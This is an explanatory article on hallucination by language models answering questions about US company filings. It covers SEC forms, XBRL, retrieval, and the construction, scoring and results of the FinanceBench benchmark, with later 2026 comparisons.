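# Factual errors and hallucination in language models answering financial questions, and what FinanceBench found

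## Company filings, analysts' questions and what counts as a hallucination

Analysts, investors and accountants ask language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, questions about companies, such as how much revenue a firm earned last year, whether its profit margin rose, or how much of its debt falls due soon. The answers are usually in filings, the documents that listed companies must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets. A model may nevertheless give a figure that differs from the one in the filing, or a reason that the filing does not support. Both are hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact although they are false or the source does not support them.

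Error rates vary widely with the model and how it searches the filings. On FinanceBench, a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with a search system answered 81% of 150 questions incorrectly or not at all. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) reported that a newer model that could search the filings in several steps answered 92% correctly on the same test.

### What companies file

The annual report on Form 10-K is the most comprehensive of these documents, and most US public companies must file one each year. SEC rules fix the order of topics, so an analyst can find the main risks in Item 1A, management's account of the year in Item 7, and the financial statements with their explanatory notes in Item 8. An independent accountant audits the statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify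 the report. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the agency sets the topics and reviews compliance but does not vouch for the accuracy of any filing.

After each of the first three fiscal quarters, a company files a shorter report, Form 10-Q. An accountant reviews its statements but need not audit them, and a review gives no basis for an audit opinion, as the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains. The fourth quarter has no 10-Q because the 10-K covers it, so a reader who wants fourth-quarter cash flow will often have to subtract the nine-month figure from the full-year figure. In *Semiannual Reporting*, the SEC also proposes letting companies replace the 10-Q with a half-yearly Form 10-S. This was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which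 a group of professors argue that the agency overstates the benefits.

Companies use Form 8-K to report news that cannot wait for the next quarterly or annual report, in most cases within four business days of the event. Many companies also use it for the earnings release, a press release that summarizes the quarter or year before the full statements appear in the 10-Q or 10-K. A company uses Item 4.02 of the form to report that it believes investors should no longer rely on statements it issued earlier, because they contain an error. The corrected statements can follow much later, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*.

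### The statements, and what identifies a figure

Most numerical questions draw on three tables. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares the income statement to a set of stairs, with sales at the top, a cost deducted at each step down, and net income at the bottom. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a single day, and assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. The cash flow statement, like the income statement, covers a period, and it tracks cash that came in or went out through operations, investment and financing. A fourth statement follows changes in shareholders' equity. Analysts can find spending on new plants in the cash flow statement and details of the company's pension obligations in the notes.

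A number copied out of one of these tables means little by itself. It belongs to a company, a concept (revenue, say, or net loss), a period, a unit such as dollars or shares, a scale and an accounting basis. The ride-hailing company Lyft's results for the last quarter of 2023, in the corrected release that Lyft (2024) put out, show how easily a reader can lose one of these:

- The net loss was $26.3 million for the quarter and $340.3 million for the year. Both figures stand in the same row of the same table.
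- That table is in millions. The balance sheet further down is in thousands, so the entry of 558,636 for cash means $558.6 million. Anyone who carries the first table's scale over to the second arrives at $558.6 billion.
- Under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard rules for US companies, Lyft made a loss in the quarter. Its "Adjusted EBITDA", which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation, stock-based pay and several other items, was a profit of $66.6 million. The SEC permits such adjusted measures if the company shows how they differ from the closest GAAP figure.
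- Lyft gives its adjusted margin as 1.8%, because it divides by gross bookings, the total that it invoices to riders. Division by revenue, the more common method, would give 5.4%.

Companies must also supply figures from their financial statements in machine-readable form. XBRL is an international standard for tagging these figures. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of a company, Acme, that made a profit of $10 million in 2013. The tags link the value to the concept "Profit", the unit, the period and the company. In Inline XBRL, the version the SEC requires, the tags are inside the readable document. If a table is in millions, a scale factor converts a printed 4,200 into 4,200,000,000.

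Software that uses the tags therefore avoids much of the ambiguity in a printed table. XBRL International's *Structured data could unlock AI's potential in finance* (2024) criticized FinanceBench for giving the models PDF copies instead of tagged data. The organization said that GPT-4 did far better with tagged data in a trial it ran. The claim is plausible but weakly supported, because the organization exists to promote the standard, spent only an hour or two on the trial and published no scores. The tags can also be wrong. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported the market value of its publicly held shares as $800 million in the readable filing and $8 billion in the tags. XBRL US (2025) reported that the agency found scaling errors in the same item again in 10-Ks for fiscal 2024.

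### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A number such as 4,200 may take two or three tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If the text so far ends with "the operating margin was", a percentage is a probable continuation, and the model can produce one even if no matching figure appears earlier in the text.

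A model's context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once, including the question, any documents and the reply. The 84 filings that Suresh and colleagues searched average about 116,000 tokens, or 140 pages. Their system starts to condense its material at 128,000 tokens, and one average filing would take up nine-tenths of that. Some models accept a million tokens, enough for eight such filings, but that is still few for comparing companies across an industry over a decade.

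Retrieval is the usual way around the limit. A search program looks through a collection of documents for passages that bear on the question and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives. The model can then take its figure from the filing instead of from what it retained in training. But the result depends on the search, and Suresh and colleagues point out that in the standard arrangement the search system chooses the passages before the model has begun to reason about the question.

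### A small question, worked through

An analyst might routinely ask what the operating margin of Harrow Tools, an invented company, was in fiscal 2025. The formula in the SEC guide is income from operations divided by net revenues. Harrow's income statement is short, with figures in USD millions.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenues | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| Cost of sales | 2,520 | 2,418 |
| Gross profit | 1,680 | 1,482 |
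| Selling and administrative expenses | 966 | 936 |
| Research and development | 126 | 117 |
| Restructuring costs | 84 | 0 |
| Income from operations | 504 | 429 |
| Interest expense | 54 | 49 |
| Income tax | 90 | 76 |
| Net income | 360 | 304 |

The answer is 504 ÷ 4,200, or 12.0%. To calculate it, a model with retrieval must find the right company's filing for the right year, find the page with this table, take each number from the right row and column, and divide correctly. The search may return last year's 10-K, or a passage from Item 7 that discusses margins without the table. Even with the correct page in the prompt, the model can still take a number from the wrong row or column or make an error in the division.

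| Slip | Calculation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures from the 2024 column | 429 ÷ 3,900 | 11.0% |
| Revenue from 2024, income from 2025 | 504 ÷ 3,900 | 12.9% |
| Net income for operating income | 360 ÷ 4,200 | 8.6% |
| Gross profit for operating income | 1,680 ÷ 4,200 | 40.0% |
| Restructuring costs added back | 588 ÷ 4,200 | 14.0% |
| Fraction upside down | 4,200 ÷ 504 = 8.33 | 8.3% |
| Revenue in billions, income in millions | 504 ÷ 4.2 = 120 | 12,000% |

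Only the last reply is obviously wrong. The 14.0% would be a fair answer to a question about the adjusted margin, but it is wrong here because the question was about the ordinary margin. If the model misreads both numbers as being in thousands, the errors cancel out and the margin is still 12.0%, but a sentence in the same reply that gives operating income as $504,000 is off by a factor of a thousand.

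### Correct answers, wrong figures, unsupported claims and refusals

A correct answer to the Harrow question is 12.0%, 12% or 0.12. Wording and rounding do not matter as long as the value matches the company, concept, period and basis in the question. Every reply in the table of slips is a wrong figure, meaning a number that the model presents as the answer but that differs from what the filing contains or implies.

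An unsupported claim is a statement for which the source gives no basis. Suppose the model adds that Harrow's margin rose because steel became cheaper. The income statement shows that cost of sales fell from 62% of revenue to 60%, which supports the rise in margin. Nothing in the statement concerns steel. The explanation might be true, but a reader who takes it to come from the filing has been misled. If the model also gives the correct figure, a test that scores only the number will count the reply as correct.

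A refusal, which FinanceBench calls a "failure to answer", is a reply in which the model says it cannot answer. It is not a hallucination, because the model has made no claim about the company. Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the evidence the model was given. A model given only Harrow's balance sheet should refuse to give an operating margin, but one with the income statement in its prompt has no good reason to refuse.

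### When the document itself is wrong

The definition of hallucination combines two tests, whether the source supports an answer and whether the answer is true, and an answer can pass one but fail the other. Lyft's earnings release of February 13, 2024, originally forecast that its adjusted margin would widen by about 500 basis points (5 percentage points) in 2024, which implied a rise from 1.6% to about 6.6%. Lyft corrected the figure to 50 basis points, which implied a margin of about 2.1%. An answer that repeated the original figure would be supported by the first release but wrong about Lyft's actual forecast.

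If a model has only the first version in its prompt and answers "500 basis points", it reproduces its source faithfully but misinforms the user about what Lyft expected. An answer of "50" would contradict the document but happen to match the company's actual forecast, whatever its margin later turned out to be. The same can happen with reported results. A model may quote revenue exactly from a 10-K that the company has since declared unreliable under Item 4.02, and a model that reads the tags in the public-float case will repeat the $8 billion figure.

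A test that marks answers against company filings, as FinanceBench does, measures whether the answers agree with the filings. An audited annual report is normally a good stand-in for the truth, and no practical test could re-audit the companies. But if a filing contains an error and an answer repeats it, the test will mark the answer correct.

### Why the stakes are high

People buy, sell and lend quickly on the basis of single numbers. Lyft's shares rose as much as 67% in after-hours trading on the mistaken forecast, according to CBS News' *Typo in Lyft earnings sends shares aloft nearly 70%*. The company corrected it in under an hour. The shares closed 35% up the next day because the results were good even with the right number, but anyone who had bought at the peak was down by about a fifth. Lyft blamed "a clerical error" and no language model was involved, but investors would have had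 the same reasons to trade on the figure if a model had produced it.

The Lyft error also came to light fast because it was so large. CBS News reported that analysts on the earnings call were already asking about the surprisingly strong margins when the company realized what had happened. Harrow's 12.9% would not raise such questions, because it is a believable margin for a company of that kind, and the reply that contains it may look the same as a correct one. To find the mistake, the reader has to open the 140-page filing, locate the income statement and redo the division, which is the work that the model was supposed to save. A reader who doesn't check may use the number in a valuation or a loan decision, which could lead to a loss and a dispute over who pays for it.

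## How FinanceBench was built and scored

In *FinanceBench*, Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) tested language models on the whole Harrow task: finding the right page of a long filing, reading the figures and working out the answer. They meant the questions to be clear-cut and to set a minimum standard that any usable system should pass. Five of the six authors worked at Patronus AI, a start-up that sold software for testing language models. The sixth, Douwe Kiela, worked at Contextual AI and Stanford University.

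Patronus AI had a commercial interest in FinanceBench's results. In its launch announcement, Patronus AI (2023) reported that leading systems "fail spectacularly" on the questions and offered customers a platform that could run the test and detect hallucinations. The company has since retired that platform, but *FinanceBench* remains available as a research dataset. Anyone can inspect 150 of the questions, along with the models' answers and marks.

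### Earlier tests that supplied the page

Two datasets from 2021 had already tested question answering on company reports. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. The system being tested gets a single page, with an average of 688 tokens and a maximum of 2,679. Chen and colleagues also excluded pages with more than one table, and tables with more than 20 rows or nested headings. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the right numbers and operations, and 59% of the answers take only one step of arithmetic.

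*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) gave the model a table and at least two paragraphs of the surrounding text. It has 16,552 questions from 182 reports, and a numerical answer needs the right scale as well as the right digits. One question is how much of a company's 2018 revenue did not come from devices. The answer is 110,360 − 5,134 = 105,226, but it is correct only with the word "million", which appears in the table's header.

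Both datasets test reading and calculation, but not whether a system can find the right page. Islam and colleagues objected that finding information in documents is a large part of what analysts do, and that firms were already using language models for it. By Suresh and colleagues' count, the filings behind the 150 open FinanceBench questions average about 170 times as many tokens as a FinQA page.

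### Three kinds of question

FinanceBench has 10,231 questions on 40 companies listed in the US, all but two of them in the S&P 500. Each question comes with a reference answer, the passage that supports it and a page number, and some also have a note on how the annotator reached the answer. The filings date from 2015 to 2023, and Islam and colleagues count 361 of them in one place and 360 in another. Three-quarters of the filings are 10-Ks, which account for 93% of the questions. The other filings are mainly 10-Qs, 8-Ks and earnings releases.

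The 925 "domain-relevant" questions are 25 standard ones that annotators answered for each of 37 companies. The open sample on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, includes "Is 3M a capital-intensive business based on FY2022 data?" The reference answer is no, because capital spending was 5.1% of revenue and fixed assets were 20% of total assets. Some of the standard questions do not suit every company (gross margin means little for a bank, for instance), so the wording often invites the model to reply that the measure is not useful and explain why.

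Annotators wrote another 1,323 "novel-generated" questions about particular companies and reports, between 15 and 80 per company. One question was which segment held back 3M's growth in 2022, excluding acquisitions and disposals. The answer is the consumer segment, which shrank by 0.9%. Islam and colleagues told the annotators to write questions that an analyst would ask and that required reasoning as well as copying. When they later reviewed the 150-question sample, they found that many of the novel-generated questions in it required only extraction.

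Software wrote the remaining 7,983 questions, which are called "metrics-generated". Two annotators first copied up to 18 basic figures, such as revenue and net income, from the three main financial statements in 10-Ks for 2015 to 2022. A program combined the figures into ratios and growth rates, then put each one into a question template. One question is about the fixed asset turnover of Activision Blizzard, a video game company, in fiscal 2019. It defines the ratio as revenue divided by the average of property, plant and equipment at the ends of fiscal 2018 and 2019, and the answer is 24.26. The templates had 22 possible openings to vary the wording, some of which gave the model the role of an investment banker or an equities analyst.

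A metrics question usually states the formula, the unit, the rounding and the financial statement to use. This makes the answer easy to mark, but it also gives the model help that a busy analyst might not provide. A domain-relevant question often leaves the formula open. For example, the sample's answer on inventory turnover at AES, a power company, divides cost of sales by year-end inventory. Averaging two year-end figures, as in the Activision question, could give a different number.

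Islam and colleagues also sorted questions by the reasoning they require. Of the 8,908 domain-relevant and metrics-generated questions, 28% need only extraction, 66% need numerical reasoning and 6% need logical reasoning, such as judging whether a ratio is healthy. These shares exclude the novel questions and mostly reflect the templates, which produced 5,786 of the 5,897 numerical questions.

### Who wrote and checked the answers

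Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with education and experience in finance, many of them treasury analysts, junior analysts or finance MBAs. Each had to pass a short screening test. Five left early because of quality problems, and the team discarded their work. Of the 15 who stayed, 13 worked on the domain-relevant and novel questions, and two extracted the figures for the metrics questions.

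A senior analyst with a background in both finance and machine learning supervised the annotators. Each week the team checked about 20 to 25 entries per annotator, or 10% to 20% of that person's output, and corrected the errors it found. At the end it reviewed about 10% of the domain-relevant and novel questions again. A second person therefore probably never checked most entries. Zhu and colleagues were stricter with TAT-QA, where one verifier checked each annotation and another approved it.

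Islam and colleagues also report no human score for FinanceBench, so a reader cannot tell how a second analyst would have done with the same filings. For FinQA, Chen and colleagues asked two outside professionals to answer 200 questions. The professionals averaged 91%, compared with 51% for untrained crowd workers.

### The 150-question sample

The published scores come from 150 questions, because people had to read every answer. Islam and colleagues took 50 questions of each type. They included two examples of each of the 25 standard domain-relevant questions and chose questions of the other two types at random. The mix of question types is therefore very different from that of the full set.

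| Question type | Full set | Share of full set | In the sample | In a sample of 150 with the full set's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-relevant | 925 | 9% | 50 | 14 |
| Novel-generated | 1,323 | 13% | 50 | 19 |
| Metrics-generated | 7,983 | 78% | 50 | 117 |

Equal groups make sense for comparing question types, since a proportional sample would have contained only 14 domain-relevant questions. But a system's score on the sample cannot be taken as its score on the full set. A system that answers 40% of metrics questions and 70% of the others correctly would score 60% on the sample but about 47% on all 10,231 questions.

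The sample is also small. If a system gets about half the questions right, its score has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points in either direction from the random choice of questions alone. Within one question type, the margin is about 14 points. A gap of two or three points between systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

According to the benchmark's current page by Islam and colleagues, these 150 questions are free for noncommercial use, but the full set requires a license. Most later researchers have therefore used the same 150, and some have trained models on them. Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024) used 100 of them to fine-tune their models in *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*. The general training data of newer models may also include the questions and answers, which would raise the models' scores without making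 them better at reading filings.

### Five ways to give a model the filing

The same question can be easy or nearly impossible depending on what the model receives with it. One question from the full set is "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold (in USD millions)?" The answer, $63,078 million, is in one row of one table. Islam and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic and Llama 2 from Meta) in five settings.

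| Setting | What the model gets besides the question | Models | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | Nothing | GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo | 2 |
| Shared vector store | Passages that a search found among all 360 filings | GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 | 3 |
| One store per filing | Passages that a search found in the right filing | GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 | 3 |
| Long context | The whole filing, or as much as fits | GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 | 4 |
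| Oracle | The pages that contain the evidence | GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo | 4 |

In the closed-book setting, the model has to recall Boeing's costs from training or decline to answer. A vector store is a database that finds passages whose numerical representations are similar to the question's. A search of the shared store can return a passage about Boeing from the wrong year or about a different company. GPT-4-Turbo's 81% failure rate comes from this shared-store setting, which Islam and colleagues considered closer to how firms work than a separate store for each filing. A separate store removes the risk of picking the wrong company or year, since someone has already chosen the document, but the search must still find the right passage in it.

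The long-context setting uses no search. Filings can run to 250 pages, and when one did not fit in a model's context window, Islam and colleagues kept only the first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. They justified the cut by saying that nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts of the documents. It may have affected many of the filings given to Claude 2, because the model's 100,000-token window was smaller than the average filing in the sample.

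In the oracle setting, the model gets the page that the annotator used or, for a metrics question, the relevant financial statements. It still has to choose the right row and column and do the arithmetic. Islam and colleagues acknowledged that the setting is unrealistic, but it is useful because it resembles the setup in FinQA and TAT-QA. If a model fails with the shared store but succeeds with the oracle pages, the search probably caused the failure.

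In the long-context and oracle settings, Islam and colleagues also tested two prompt orders. The filing or page came before the question by default and after it in the other version. Testing two models in both orders gave four configurations for each of these settings, and all five settings together had 16 configurations. With 150 questions per configuration, this produced 2,400 answers.

The team collected the answers in November 2023, with the temperature (how randomly the model chooses each token) set close to zero. It did not test calculators or other tools, leaving those to later research. The results therefore reflect fairly plain systems of that time and are of little use for predicting the performance of an agent that can search again when the first passages are useless.

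### How people marked the answers

A member of the research team read each answer and marked it correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. The team discussed difficult cases and spot-checked marks for every model. Graders accepted very small rounding differences and a change of unit, such as billions where the question specified millions. They also accepted valid answers that differed from the reference, which mattered most for questions of judgment.

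A correct final answer was not always enough. If the model's logic or calculation explicitly contradicted the evidence behind the reference answer, the graders marked the reply incorrect. Chen and colleagues had met the same problem in FinQA, where a system sometimes reached the right number by chance, and they scored the steps of the calculation separately. Applied to Harrow Tools, whose operating margin was 12.0%, the FinanceBench rules would give these marks:

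| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| 12%, from $0.504 billion divided by $4.2 billion | Correct |
| 12.9% | Incorrect |
| 12.0%, from operating income of $600 million and revenue of $5 billion | Incorrect |
| 12.0%, and the margin rose because steel became cheaper | Probably correct |
| No access to the filing, but the income statement would have the figures | Failure to answer |

The steel explanation would probably pass because the rule applies only to reasoning that contradicts the evidence. FinanceBench's count of incorrect answers therefore probably understates hallucination.

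The refusal in the last row counts as a failure, even though a model without the filing has good reason to refuse. Islam and colleagues still reported refusals separately from wrong answers, and wrote that a refusal is arguably preferable because it is less likely to mislead.

FinanceBench has no mark for a partly correct answer. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes two later tests with finer scales. Fin-RATE (2026) has a "Partial" label, and FinRank counts an answer as correct only if the system also returns at least one passage that supports it. FinanceBench records the supporting page for every question, but its graders did not require a model to cite it.

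The reference entries also contain errors. The sample correctly gives Adobe's operating margin in fiscal 2022 as 34.6%, which is operating income of $6,098 million divided by total revenue of $17,606 million. But the note on the calculation divides by $16,388 million, which is Adobe's subscription revenue alone and gives 37.2%. A grader who relied on the note could penalize a model for dividing correctly. Readers can find such errors because the files of Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* include the source filings and the marked answers for all 150 questions.

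### Limits that Islam and colleagues acknowledged

Each FinanceBench question stands alone, whereas analysts tend to ask a series of questions and adjust each one to the last reply. Islam and colleagues considered single questions the priority. ConvFinQA, a 2022 extension of FinQA with 3,892 conversations, already tested models on series of questions, but like FinQA it did not require them to find the relevant pages.

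The benchmark also leaves out private documents, which matter in fields such as venture capital. Its companies are mostly large, and their filings are audited and well written. Models could well be less accurate on a small company's untidy accounts.

No FinanceBench question compares two companies. Islam and colleagues left out such questions because the analysts they interviewed mostly asked about one company at a time, and because handling two documents is much harder for a model. The second reason suggests that FinanceBench scores overstate how well a system would compare competitors. Later tests have filled this gap. For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), experts with experience at banks and hedge funds wrote 537 questions and were told to make each one require several documents. Fin-RATE includes questions that compare companies and questions that follow one company over time.

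Models can answer some questions, such as what industry a company operates in, from general knowledge, which raises their scores. Other questions have reference answers that a competent analyst could dispute. One asks whether 3M's quick ratio, a measure of how easily a company can pay its short-term debts, showed reasonably healthy liquidity in mid-2023. The reference answer is no, because current assets minus inventories, divided by current liabilities, is below 1: (15,754 − 5,280) ÷ 10,936 = 0.96.

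An analyst might accept 0.96 as healthy enough for a company of 3M's size, or might use another formula. When Nguyen and colleagues asked their system a similar question about Verizon, it divided the sum of cash and receivables by current liabilities and got 0.54. That formula leaves out prepaid expenses and other current assets, which the 3M formula includes. The rule on valid alternatives lets a grader accept either approach, but the mark then depends partly on the grader's view of the accounting.

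## What FinanceBench found and how models do on the same questions now

Scores on FinanceBench in 2023 depended mainly on what the model received with the question. GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% of the 150 questions correctly with no document and 85% when given the right pages. Islam and colleagues give full counts for eight of their 16 configurations. They left GPT-4 out of the main results because GPT-4-Turbo did better, and reported the reversed prompt order separately.

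The last column of the table shows the error rate among attempted answers, which is wrong answers divided by right plus wrong answers, excluding refusals.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Share correct | Error rate among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, closed book | 14 | 5 | 131 | 9% | 26% |
| Llama 2, shared store | 29 | 104 | 17 | 19% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, shared store | 29 | 20 | 101 | 19% | 41% |
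| Llama 2, one store per filing | 62 | 81 | 7 | 41% | 57% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one store per filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 50% | 18% |
| Claude 2, long context | 114 | 32 | 4 | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, long context | 118 | 26 | 6 | 79% | 18% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, oracle | 128 | 22 | 0 | 85% | 15% |

Islam and colleagues report 126 refusals for the closed-book run, but their row and column totals both require 131.

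### What the 81% failure rate consists of

With the shared store, GPT-4-Turbo failed on 121 of the 150 questions. It refused to answer 101 and answered 20 wrongly, so about five in six failures gave the user no false figure.

Llama 2 used the same search and also answered 29 questions correctly, but it refused only 17 and answered 104 wrongly. An analyst using GPT-4-Turbo would usually still have had to open the filing, while one using Llama 2 would have received a wrong answer to about seven questions in ten. Both models answered 19% of the questions correctly, but with one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, GPT-4-Turbo would score 9 and Llama 2 would score minus 75.

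GPT-4-Turbo often refused to answer, and the answers it did give were unreliable. It attempted 49 questions and got 20 of them (41%) wrong.

Both figures are subject to sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for 29 correct answers out of 150 runs from about 14% to 26%, and even the upper end is poor accuracy. The 41% error rate is based on only 49 answers, so its interval is wider, from about 28% to 55%.

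FinanceBench's headline figure of 19% accuracy is for a model using one way of searching, and the same model reached 79% when the filing was in its prompt. Later writers have sometimes missed this distinction. For example, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) gives 19% as the accuracy of FinanceBench's best model.

### How much of the failure came from the search

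GPT-4-Turbo's 121 failures divide roughly into three groups, based on its results in three settings. It got 22 questions wrong even with the evidence pages in the prompt. It got 53 more wrong when it had to rely on a search of the right filing, and another 46 when the search covered all the filings together.

By this count, 44% of the failures come from finding the right passage in a filing, 38% from picking out the right filing, and 18% from reading and calculation. These shares are approximate because they come from comparing totals rather than following each question from one setting to the next. Another grader might also have accepted some of the 22.

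The long-context result supports the same conclusion. With the filing already chosen for it and no search step, GPT-4-Turbo answered 118 questions correctly, only ten fewer than when it was given the evidence pages. Islam and colleagues still considered long prompts unrealistic for firms in 2023, because they were slow and expensive and could not hold the largest documents.

Poor search results led mostly to refusals from GPT-4-Turbo and mostly to wrong answers from Llama 2. GPT-4-Turbo gave 22 wrong answers with the evidence pages, 17 with one store per filing and 20 with the shared store, while its refusals rose from 0 to 58 to 101. When Llama 2 went from one store per filing to the shared store, it gave 33 fewer correct answers, 23 more wrong answers and 10 more refusals.

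A better score can come with more false answers. GPT-4-Turbo's answers were much more likely to be right when it had the whole filing in its prompt than when it used the shared store. But it gave 26 wrong answers instead of 20, because it almost stopped refusing to answer. Islam and colleagues found this pattern concerning for both long-context models.

### Prompt order and question type

The long-context scores in the table come from the default prompts, which put the filing before the question. When Islam and colleagues put the question first, GPT-4-Turbo's share of correct answers fell from 79% to 25%, and Claude 2's from 76% to 37%. The order made far more difference than the choice between the two models, which were three points apart with the filing first.

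Islam and colleagues suggest that the models failed to use the question when many thousands of tokens came after it. The oracle setting supports this explanation, because the prompt there included only a few pages and the drop did not occur. GPT-4-Turbo scored 89% with the question first and 85% with it last, a difference of about six questions that could easily be chance.

Models generally did worst on the metrics-generated questions, such as the one on Activision Blizzard's asset turnover. These often need figures from several parts of a filing. In the long-context setting, however, GPT-4-Turbo did better on them than on any other type, and they were Claude 2's second-best type. Islam and colleagues infer that retrieving the figures is part of the difficulty. Metrics questions make up a much larger share of the full set than of the sample, so the shared-store systems would probably have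 scored below 19% on all 10,231 questions.

### What the answers looked like

Some wrong answers were off by a small margin and others by several orders of magnitude. Models also made up legal information and reported that a measure had fallen when it had risen. Islam and colleagues worried most about wrong answers that looked well justified, sometimes with pages of calculation, because users find these harder to catch. A few replies did not address the question, which the researchers took as a sign of guessing.

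The best correct answers were more useful than the reference answers. They cited several pieces of evidence, gave changes in both dollars and percentages, and explained each step. Claude 2 and GPT-4-Turbo produced many of these in the long-context setting, but they also gave 58 wrong answers between them in that setting, so a detailed explanation did not guarantee a correct answer.

Refusals also varied in quality. Some included directions for finding or calculating the figure. Others gave only a general limitation as the reason. For example, one reply declined to give Boeing's production forecast for 2023 on the grounds that the model lacked access to real-time data.

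### Criticisms of the 2023 results

Islam and colleagues built a search system that was simple even for its time, using off-the-shelf parts. These were LangChain, a toolkit for applications that use language models, a Chroma database, and an OpenAI model that turns text into numerical representations. Many FinanceBench questions name the company and the year. Using those two facts to choose the filing before searching would in effect have turned the shared store into a separate store for each filing, and GPT-4-Turbo answered 50% of questions correctly with separate stores. XBRL International's complaint about PDF copies also concerns what the models received.

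Islam and colleagues called their retrieval a simple baseline and invited others to try better search and fine-tuning. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment, but it limits what we can conclude from the 81%. The 85% from the oracle setting is a better measure of GPT-4-Turbo's ability to read a set of accounts.

The small sample matters more for comparing close scores than for the headline result, where even the top of the 14% to 26% interval is very low. Claude 2 and GPT-4-Turbo were four questions apart in the long-context setting, which is too few to rank them.

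Ambiguous questions are a more serious difficulty. Islam and colleagues concede that some reference answers are "valid but still contestable", though they consider the answers high quality overall. Their graders accepted other defensible answers, which probably raised the scores. Tesseract Academy, in *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), reviewed the released marks and noted that the graders had passed answers with the right overall judgment even when a figure differed from the reference. Strict automatic marking would lower the scores by failing some good answers that use a different formula.

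Patronus AI had a commercial reason to welcome low scores, which Islam and colleagues do not discuss among the test's limitations. The abstract gives the model's 81% failure rate with the shared store but omits its 21% failure rate with the filing in its prompt.

Patronus AI published the answers and marks, so others can check them. Tesseract Academy's recount gave 19.3% correct for GPT-4-Turbo with the shared store, which matches the paper. A recount cannot show that each mark was fair, but readers can compare any mark with the answer. Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft list a score of 24% for conventional retrieval, which gives the result some outside support. According to the benchmark's current page by Islam and colleagues, Patronus AI now develops training data for advanced AI, a business that also benefits when models have visible weaknesses.

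Another criticism, made in *Auditable by Construction* (2026), is that FinanceBench rewards looking up facts in a single document. The criticism is partly self-interested, because the paper proposes a system that follows links between pieces of information, an ability FinanceBench barely tests. It is still fair, since no FinanceBench question compares two companies. High scores therefore show that a system can find and use facts in one company's filing, which is a narrower skill than financial analysis.

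### Errors in the published reference answers

Tesseract Academy also checked whether the reference answers match in the two published files that contain them. It could compare the numbers for 51 questions, and for 15 of these they differed by a factor of exactly 100, because one file gave a percentage, such as 1.9%, and the other gave the ratio, 0.019.

This probably did little harm in 2023, when people graded the answers and accepted answers in different units. But a program that compares answers with the wrong file could mark correct answers as incorrect on those 15 questions, a tenth of the sample.

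The page numbers are also easy to misread because they count the first page of the PDF as page 0. Anyone who treats them as ordinary page numbers will fetch the page before the right one. Tesseract Academy found this offset for all 187 evidence pages that it could locate. A researcher who rebuilt the oracle setting without correcting for the offset would give the model the wrong pages and wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the model.

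Tesseract Academy is a small organization, but it has published its code, and its checks are simple enough for others to repeat. The checks cover only whether the files are consistent. All 189 quoted passages appear in the page text supplied with them, but the reference answers drawn from those passages could still be wrong.

Audits of other finance tests suggest that some of FinanceBench's reference answers are wrong. The blogger theagenticanalyst reported in *finance ai benchmarks are misleading* that 2.2% of the answers in FinRetrieval had errors, mostly slips such as transposed digits. The blogger also found problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions, including reference answers that contradicted their own inputs.

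If FinanceBench had errors at similar rates, between 3 and 18 of its 150 public answers would be wrong. This is only a rough estimate, because different people wrote each test. But a system could then read every filing correctly and still score well below 100%, and a gap of a few points between top-scoring systems may not reflect a difference in quality.

### Scores on the same questions in 2026

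Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest recent equivalent to the shared-store test in *Bad Genius*. They gave OpenAI's gpt-5.4 search tools and 366 filings, including the 84 that contain the evidence for the public questions. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could choose its own searches and open documents over several steps. On 45 of the questions, with five attempts at each, it averaged 76.9% correct, with a 95% interval of 67% to 86%. In a separate run on all 150 questions, it averaged 73.2%, with an interval of 67% to 79%.

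Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mint-Agent*, tested how well models answer when they don't have to search. Each model had a single turn and received the material it needed with the question. This setup is closest to FinanceBench's 2023 oracle setting. The models' scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 150.

| System | How it got the evidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
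| GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | One shared store of 360 filings | 150 | 19% |
| gpt-5.4 agent (2026) | Its own searches of 366 filings | 150 | 73% |
| gpt-5.4 agent (2026) | Its own searches of 366 filings | 45 | 77% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | Supplied with the question | 150 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Supplied with the question | 150 | 85% |
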